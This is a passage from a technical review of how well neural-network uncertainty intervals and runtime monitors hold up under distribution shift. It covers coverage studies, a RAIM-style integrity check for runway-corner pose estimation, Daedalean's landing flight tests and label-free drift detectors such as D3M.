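| Cell count | trained on 50 to 150 cells, tested on 1 to 200 | 54% (Gaussian), 59% (Gaussian ensemble) |
| Regional wealth from satellite images | other African countries | 82% to 89% |
| Heart chamber volume | trained on contracted hearts, tested on filled ones | 60% to 80% |
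| Skin lesion area | Austria to Australia | 82% at best |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | other hospitals | 55% to 70% for most methods |
| Building area from the air | American cities to rural Austria | 81% at best |

The cell counts show how badly intervals can fail outside the training range. Overall, the intervals covered 54% to 59% of the test counts. If those counts are spread evenly and the intervals still cover 90% of the ones inside the training range, they cover only about 18% to 28% of the ones outside it.

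The chair-angle task is the closest to pose estimation. In one test, the networks were trained on angles from 15° to 75° and tested on angles from 0° to 90°. In another, the training set lacked angles between 30° and 60°. In both tests, coverage dropped sharply for all five methods. When Gustafsson and colleagues widened the gap in steps, coverage fell each time.

Ensembles did best overall on the real images, but none of the five methods reached 90% coverage on any of those datasets. The researchers also tried withholding predictions for images with unfamiliar features. With the Gaussian output, this raised coverage on the shifted cell counts from 54% to 89%, but only about half the images received predictions. On the heart images, coverage rose only from 73% to 75%, although the method rejected 29% of them.

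Lawal and colleagues compared twelve methods in 2026, using tables of engineering data instead of images. Each method's intervals were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. They tested each method with no shift between training and test data, with a mild shift in which the two overlapped, and with a hard shift. In five of the seven datasets, the hard shift required extrapolation, for example to ships faster than any in training. The table shows averages over all seven datasets, with one exception. The hard-shift figures for weighted conformal prediction use only the four datasets in which it gave any finite intervals. Interval widths are given as fractions of the target's full range.

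| Method | No shift | Mild shift | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 56% |
| Gaussian process with conformal scaling | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |
| Weighted conformal, answered cases only | 96% | 95% | 88% | 36% |

A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose estimated uncertainty grows with distance from the training inputs. This makes its intervals more likely to contain the true value but can also make them too wide to be useful. On one dataset, with default settings, the intervals contained the true value in every test case but were twice as wide as the target's entire range.

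Under the hard shift, weighted conformal prediction abstained in 85% of cases on average, although it looks best in the last row. On concrete samples, it answered only 3% and covered 67% of those. It abstained mainly because a few heavily weighted cases dominated the calibration set, not because the density ratio was poorly estimated. Under the mild shift, where Lawal and colleagues could calculate the exact ratio on six datasets, the method abstained in 28% of cases with exact weights and 26% with estimated ones.

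The ensemble's intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger, with a median correlation of 0.65 under the hard shift, but they were still too narrow. Multiplying all the widths by a larger factor could restore the coverage, but finding that factor requires labelled data from the new conditions. Tuning on the training distribution was no substitute, because improvements there had practically no correlation (0.04) with improvements under the hard shift.

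These percentages don't apply to image networks, which extrapolate differently from models with a few numerical inputs. Still, in both studies, good coverage on familiar data did not predict good coverage after the data shifted.

### Why some models lose more coverage than others

In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) asks whether the loss can be predicted before deployment. The data are again tables, this time of business records from supply chains, and the models are classifiers built from decision trees. For a classifier, conformal prediction outputs a set of classes that should contain the right one in 90% of cases.

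Lee trained models for eight tasks on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on records from the following months and tested them on records from after July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. All eight tasks faced the same disruption, but coverage fell by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points, depending on the task. Standard shift detectors raised an alarm for every task but didn't indicate which losses would be large.

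The share of a model's total feature importance that belonged to its most important feature predicted the loss better. Across the eight tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss. In the worst case, one feature had 54% of the importance. Exceptions included a model with a share of 43% that lost almost nothing because its second feature stayed stable.

The ball network that depends entirely on apparent size has a similar weakness, but Lee's measure isn't ready for use on position regressors. The correlation was only 0.43 for small neural networks and 0.30 for random forests, another kind of tree model. An image also has no short list of named features to compare by importance.

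### The 2025 aircraft-landing system

When a network predicts several positions that must be geometrically consistent, an engineer can use that geometry to check its error bars. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) presents such a check for aircraft approaching a runway. The network finds the four corners of the runway in the image, and a PnP solver calculates the aircraft's pose from these corners and their known positions on the ground.

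For each runway corner, the network outputs two pixel coordinates, computed by a soft-argmax layer, and a standard deviation for each coordinate. Valentin and colleagues trained it with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood on LARD, a public collection of runway images. The solver divides each corner's mismatch by its standard deviation, so uncertain corners affect the pose less.

The mean error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels across three standard networks used as the feature extractor, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels when fully connected layers produced the coordinates. All versions ran at 30 to 60 images per second on a consumer laptop.

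The network's uncertainty estimates, typically a standard deviation of about one pixel, were close to calibrated but slightly too small. Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20%. If the errors are normally distributed, an uncorrected 90% interval contains the true value about 83% of the time. The validation images came from a random split and showed the runway already cropped from a larger picture, so the result applies to familiar conditions. The researchers added the check because they expect that the network can be confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar images.

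The check adapts Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM), which GPS receivers in aircraft use to detect faulty satellite signals. Four corners supply eight pixel coordinates, but a pose has only six unknowns, so two pieces of information are left over. The program projects the corners back into the image from the estimated pose and compares them with the network's output. If rᵢ is the difference in coordinate i and σᵢ is the stated standard deviation, the test statistic is

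s = Σ rᵢ² / σᵢ²

When the errors match the stated uncertainties, s approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The probability that s exceeds a threshold t is then exp(−t/2), so rejecting every image with s above 9.2 gives 1% false alarms. If the standard deviations are too small by the 20% mentioned above, false alarms rise to about 4%. If they are too large, the test misses more faults.

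On ordinary validation images, s closely followed the theoretical distribution. Valentin and colleagues then simulated a mistake they had seen the network make, in which it put the far end of the runway 184 m from its true position. The values of s for these cases were clearly separate from those for ordinary images. This is good evidence that the check catches large errors of this kind, but the test doesn't show how small an error it can detect.

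### Errors that the check catches and errors that pass

A simpler scene shows what the check can detect. A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels faces a wall 10 m away. The wall has three marks, one straight ahead and one 2 m to each side, which should appear at −200, 0 and 200 pixels. The camera's distance and sideways position are unknown, so the three measurements are one more than is needed to find them. If each measurement has a standard deviation of one pixel, a threshold of 6.6 gives a 1% false alarm rate.

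| Error in the marks | Estimated distance | Estimated sideways position | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 m | 0 m | 0 |
| Middle mark 30 pixels to the right | 10 m | 0.1 m left | 600 |
| Right mark 30 pixels to the right | 9.3 m | 0.1 m left | 150 |
| All three marks 30 pixels to the right | 10 m | 0.3 m left | 0 |
| Both outer marks 30 pixels outwards | 8.7 m | 0 m | 0 |

The check catches an error in a single mark because no camera position can explain it. If all three marks shift together, they look exactly as they would from a camera 0.3 m further left. The solver finds that wrong position and the marks fit it perfectly, so the check detects nothing. The last row has the largest distance error, but it also passes because the marks look just as they would from a closer camera.

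Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their check weakens as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it can miss a fault completely when the errors are perfectly correlated. This could happen if the network located the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, because all four corners would fit a plausible pose, but relative to the wrong runway.

A small error in a single keypoint can also pass the check. If the right mark in the example is off by 6 pixels, s is 6.0, just below the threshold, and the distance is wrong by 0.15 m. In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) calculate how far such undetected errors can move the pose. For each keypoint that might be faulty, their method finds the error that moves the pose most while leaving the smallest mismatch. It then calculates how large this error could be before the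 check would probably catch it, and adds a margin for ordinary noise. The result is a protection level, a limit that the pose error should exceed only with a very small stated probability. If the protection level is larger than the operation allows, the aircraft has to use other instruments.

With only four corners, the calculation can account for just one faulty keypoint at a time, because calculating a pose requires at least three others. If the network mistakes another line for the edge of the runway, two corners shift together. Bruvik and colleagues recommend adding keypoints, such as the markings at the start of the runway, to account for such cases.

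The stated probability also depends on how often keypoints fail. GPS engineers have years of records on satellite faults, but no comparable data exist for neural networks. Bruvik and colleagues assume that keypoints fail with equal probability and independently of one another. Mistaking one runway for another violates that assumption, and only a separate source of position, such as GPS, would reveal the error.

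## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and estimating error without labels

Activation rules and conformal intervals both come from labelled images that resemble those the network will process in use. Once a system is operating, an engineer usually has new images and the network's outputs, but no true positions. A program can still measure how much the new images differ from the training images, but estimating the error from that difference requires an assumption about how images and positions are related.

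### Scores for a single image

Many detectors for classifiers reject an image when its highest class probability is low. A regressor that outputs only coordinates has no class probabilities, so its detectors use the image itself or the features in a late layer.

A common score is the distance in feature space. The engineer records the features φ(x) of every training image and calculates their mean m and covariance matrix S. The score of a new image is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

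d²(x) = (φ(x) − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ(x) − m)

This measures each difference in standard deviations and accounts for features that normally rise and fall together.

Suppose a layer of the ball network has two features. One increases with the ball's width in the image, and the other increases as the point where the ball touches the floor gets lower in the image. Over the training images, each has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Nearby balls look wider and touch the floor lower, so the two features are correlated, with a coefficient of 0.9.

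| Image | Width feature | Contact feature | d² | Feature norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ball, nearby | 6 | 6 | 1.1 | 8.5 |
| Large ball, farther away | 6 | 4 | 20 | 7.2 |

For the large ball, the features differ from their means by 1 and −1, so d² = (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²) = 20. If the features follow a normal distribution, only 1% of familiar images score above 9.2. A detector with that threshold rejects the large ball because the combination of feature values is unusual, even though each value is ordinary by itself. Real layers have many more features, so engineers usually set the threshold from the scores of held-out familiar images.

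Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a network separate from the position regressor. The autoencoder learns to compress the training images into a short list of numbers and rebuild the images from them. The score is the squared difference between an image and its rebuilt version, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar images. But a ball 40 pixels wide covers less than 2% of a 360 × 200 image, so a new floor pattern can affect the score far more than a ball of an unfamiliar size.

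The feature norm, ‖φ(x)‖, is the length of the feature vector. Kang and colleagues found that features often shrink on unfamiliar images but grow on adversarial ones, so the engineer should reject images with unusually small or unusually large norms. In the example, this score misses the large ball because the ball's norm of 7.2 is close to 7.1, the norm of the average features.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

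The large ball scores 20 whether the later layers use the width feature or the contact feature, but the output is correct in only one of these cases.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should predict whether a given model errs on a given input. They call the set of inputs on which a model is correct its scope. They discuss mainly classifiers, but for a position regressor with tolerance τ, the scope would be all images on which |f(x) − y| ≤ τ. Two networks trained on the same images can have different scopes, although the same inputs are unfamiliar to both.

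The boundary of a scope is also easier to define than the boundary of a distribution. When Guérin and colleagues brightened ordinary photographs, one network's accuracy fell by about 13% but stayed above 80%. Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether such photographs are out-of-distribution, but they can use the labels to check whether each output is correct.

The following invented counts show how much the difference can matter.

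| | Correct output | Wrong output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Unfamiliar image | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar images rejects all 200 of them. It catches 60 of the 100 wrong outputs but also discards 140 correct ones, so only 30% of its rejections prevent an error. A more realistic detector might reject 95% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones, regardless of whether the output is correct. The last row of the next table describes a monitor that misses most of the unfamiliar images but is better at finding errors.

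| Monitor | Unfamiliar images rejected | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong outputs among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 10.0% |
| Perfect detector of unfamiliarity | 200 of 200 | 60 of 100 | 140 of 900 | 5.0% |
| Realistic detector of unfamiliarity | 190 of 200 | 59 of 100 | 171 of 900 | 5.3% |
| Monitor aimed at errors | 70 of 200 | 80 of 100 | 50 of 900 | 2.3% |

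If retraining reduced the wrong outputs on unfamiliar images from 60 to 10, the perfect detector would still reject the same 200 images, but only 5% of its rejections would prevent an error.

Guérin and colleagues measured this effect on 27 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar images, with two network architectures. They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a perfect detector. When the unfamiliar images showed classes absent from training, the detector missed more than 7% of the networks' errors in most experiments. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were adversarial or had changed brightness, blur or resolution, and it rejected many correct outputs.

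The experiments with changed appearance are more relevant to position regressors. A classifier will mislabel any object whose class isn't among its labels, so rejecting that object is always justified. But a regressor may still estimate an unfamiliar object's position correctly.

They also compared six real detectors and found that the ranking depended on whether the task was to find unfamiliar images or errors. A detector called Outside-the-Box, which rejects features outside the ranges seen in training, found the largest share of errors but did not stand out at finding unfamiliar images. The researchers used the test labels to choose the best threshold for the other five, but an engineer wouldn't have those labels in operation.

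One easy improvement was to fit the detector only to training images that the network classified correctly. With this change, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, while its precision stayed at about 68%. For a position regressor, the equivalent is to leave out training images on which its error exceeds the tolerance.

### The runway-landing system

Daedalean, a Swiss company, built a position regressor with detectors of this kind and tested it in flight with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the system. One network finds the runway in the camera image. Four others, trained from different random seeds, each take a 128 × 128 crop and estimate six numbers that describe the runway's shape and position in the image.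 Ordinary software converts the averaged estimates into the aircraft's pose, using the runway's width from a database.

Some of the detectors are simple checks. The system uses satellite and motion-sensor data to confirm that the aircraft is roughly where it should be for a landing. It also measures image properties such as brightness, contrast and sharpness, and rejects images whose values fall outside set limits.

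Another detector uses the uncertainty of the four networks. Let Vᵢⱼ(x) be the combined covariance of estimates i and j, which includes both the noise each network expects and the disagreement between networks. If σ̄ᵢ is the typical standard deviation of estimate i on the training images, the score is

score(x) = ‖ Vᵢⱼ(x) / (σ̄ᵢ·σ̄ⱼ) ‖

where the double bars are a matrix norm, a single number for the size of the whole 6 × 6 table. If an angle's standard deviation is normally 0.5° but is 1.5° for a new image, the angle's own entry is 9 instead of about 1. Balduzzi and colleagues note that a familiar image that is hard to measure can also get a high score. Using only the disagreement between networks would avoid this.

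The flight tests in Florida in March 2021 consisted of eighteen approaches on two flights. The system worked well on a runway from its training set. It also worked well on a runway outside that set, at Vero Beach, with severe sun glare and deliberate sharp turns. A detector that rejected every new runway would have withheld useful guidance there.

On a second unseen runway at Vero Beach, two of the four approaches went well. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first and the system failed to lock on to the intended one. Its uncertainty was very high, so it gave no guidance. This is the clearest case of uncertainty working as a warning, but Balduzzi and colleagues don't specifically attribute it to the score described above.

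The system wrongly accepted some images and unnecessarily refused others. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges that looked like the ends of a runway. In the evening, it did not detect a runway that FAA pilots could see.

On an approach to Vero Beach, the system slightly underestimated the distance and altitude because the database had the wrong runway width. The calculated distance is proportional to that width, so a width 5% too small makes the distance 5% too short. No detector that examines only the image or the network's features can find this error.

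### Aviation monitors since 2021

More recent aviation work has formalized the simple checks. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for a drone that looks for people on a landing site. The operational design domain is the conditions engineers designed the network for. Here it includes altitudes of 20 m to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10° of straight down.

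The monitor also calculates each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of visual complexity) and amount of edge detail. It compares these values with fixed limits and with their distribution in the training images. According to Torens and colleagues, the 2024 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency requires both kinds of monitoring. They conclude from flight tests that monitoring the operating conditions can support performance and safety. However, their network detects people and does not regress positions.

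These checks are easy to explain to a regulator, but they detect unfamiliar conditions rather than errors. They could accept a parallel runway, for example, because it has much the same brightness and entropy as the intended one. The runway-corner check by Valentin and colleagues is closer to a test of model scope because it checks the network's output, but it could also accept a parallel runway of the same size.

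### Watching for disagreement over a whole deployment

An engineer may also want to know whether a network has become less accurate since it entered service. A monitor that examines a batch of recent images can detect changes too small to see in any one image. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called D3M, which measures how much a classifier's predictions differ from those of slightly different versions of the same classifier.

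1. Train the classifier with a last layer that represents a probability distribution over its outputs. Samples from this distribution act as alternative classifiers, and the system uses their average prediction.
2. Draw many batches of held-out familiar images. For each batch, sample a set of alternatives and record the largest share of images on which any of them disagrees with the average prediction.
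3. Calculate the same number for a batch of new images. Raise an alarm if it is higher than in, say, 90% of the familiar batches.

If the highest disagreement is below 12% in 90% of the familiar batches and is 20% in the new one, D3M raises an alarm. When nothing has changed, it raises a false alarm for about 10% of batches. The comparison needs no labels, and the operating device doesn't have to store the training data.

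The mathematical guarantee applies to an idealised version with two classes. It considers every alternative classifier with a low error on the training distribution, and assumes that the correct label for any given input stays the same after the shift. Let ε_p be the largest disagreement that any alternative reaches on familiar inputs, ε_q the largest on new ones, and α the chosen false alarm rate. Nguyen and colleagues prove three results:

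- If no alternative disagrees more on new inputs than on familiar ones, the false alarm rate is at most α plus a term that shrinks rapidly as the training set grows.
- If ε_q is larger than ε_p, a large enough batch raises an alarm with high probability.
- If some alternative disagrees more on new inputs but ε_q is not larger than ε_p, the probability of an alarm stays on the order of α, however large the batch.

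These results concern disagreement, not error. If the error rises and the correct rule is among the alternatives, that rule must disagree more with the deployed classifier, but a rise in disagreement doesn't imply a rise in error. Nguyen and colleagues claim that it does when disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the classifier's original error and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. This condition never holds for a real shift, because that distance is the largest possible change in the probability of any event, including a disagreement, so disagreement can't rise by more than κ.

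A similar monitor could raise a false alarm for the ball network. Suppose the network follows the height rule. The size rule is equally accurate on the training images, but the two rules disagree on 40 cm balls, so the monitor would raise an alarm even though every output is correct.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts that are known to reduce accuracy. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm with batches of 50 examples and a false alarm rate of 10%. Detectron also uses disagreement, but it needs the training data and further training during operation.

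| Method | Heart disease records, other hospitals | CIFAR-10.1, newly collected photographs | Tissue images, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Ensemble | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 66% | 4% | 89% |

The CIFAR-10.1 photographs closely resemble the original ones, but classifiers make more errors on them. Feature distance almost never triggered an alarm on these photographs, while the methods based on disagreement usually did. This supports Guérin and colleagues' argument. But D3M's results were unstable. On the heart records, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between training runs.

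All these tests used classifiers. An engineer could adapt D3M to positions by counting two outputs as disagreeing when they differ by more than the tolerance, but the proofs don't cover that version.

### Reproducing a shift on labelled data

An alarm doesn't show how large the error has become. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) estimates the error by recreating the shift on old data with known labels. Its main example is a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel.

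Suppose recorded listening activity falls. Customers may be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. Or a database fault may have recorded zero activity for customers who are still listening and whose risk of cancelling is unchanged. The model receives similar inputs in both cases, but the correct labels differ.

Leest and colleagues compared two standard ways to estimate the model's performance. Reweighting gives more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new ones, as in weighted conformal intervals. Optimal transport pairs new examples with labelled ones and gives them the same labels. This assumes that the inputs changed but the labels did not. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure of classification performance from 0 to 1.

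| What changed | Assuming no change in performance | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works when its assumption is true, but does worse than assuming no change when that assumption is false. Leest and colleagues therefore look for evidence of what caused the change, such as a log of failed database lookups. They introduce the same faults at the same rate into the labelled data, then reweight the data using only variables that the faults did not affect. They run the model on this adjusted data and compare its outputs with the known labels.

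They also tested one regression task, predicting the logarithm of a trip's duration. The estimates of the model's mean absolute error were off by 0.012 to 0.014 on average, depending on the type of fault, compared with 0.017 to 0.131 when assuming no change. In these experiments, the researchers created the faults and specified for the method which ones had occurred. In a separate twelve-week example, the method failed to detect a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of customers who cancelled almost doubled for an unknown reason.

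The approach might work for some camera faults, although Leest and colleagues tested it only on tables of data. If a log shows that the camera's exposure time was halved, an engineer can darken the labelled images by the same amount and measure the network's error on them. Darkening would not reproduce the other changes in images taken at dusk, such as runway lights and long shadows.

### Why unlabelled images are not enough

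No method can estimate the error without labels under an arbitrary shift, because the same images can have different correct labels. If two deployments produce identical images but have different true positions, the network's outputs and features are the same in both, and so is the disagreement between any set of networks. A method that uses only this information and the old training data must give the same estimate for both. If the true mean errors are E₁ and E₂, that estimate is wrong by at least |E₁ − E₂|/2 in one of them.

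In an earlier example, a small ball at 5 m looked the same as a large one at 10 m. A network that always outputs 5 m has a mean error of 0 m in a deployment where every image shows the small ball, and 5 m in one where every image shows the large ball. Without labels, any estimate of the error must be the same for both deployments because their images look the same, so it is wrong by at least 2.5 m for one of them, no matter how many images are collected.

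Each method rules out some of these possibilities by assumption.

| Method | Assumption | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature distance for single images | The network errs mainly on images with unfamiliar features | Classification by Guérin and colleagues; image regression by Gustafsson and colleagues |
| Uncertainty of an ensemble | The networks disagree, or expect more noise, where they are wrong | Image regression, including the runway system |
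| Limits on operating conditions and image statistics | The network is accurate everywhere within the limits | The runway system and a detector of people |
| Accuracy on the line | A new network lies on the same line as those already measured | Classification and object poses from keypoints |
| D3M | The correct label for each input stays the same, and disagreement rises where errors do | Classification only |
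| Reweighting | The same input still implies the same distribution of labels, and the labelled data include inputs like the new ones | Classification, and regression on tables of data |
| Optimal transport | The shift changed the inputs but not their labels | Classification and the trip-duration task |
| Reproducing the shift | The engineer has identified the important changes, and the labelled data represent the rest | Classification and the trip-duration task |

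An engineer can avoid these assumptions by measuring the true positions for a random sample of the new images. If the absolute errors have a standard deviation of 1 m, 100 labelled images give an estimate of the mean absolute error with a standard error of 0.1 m.
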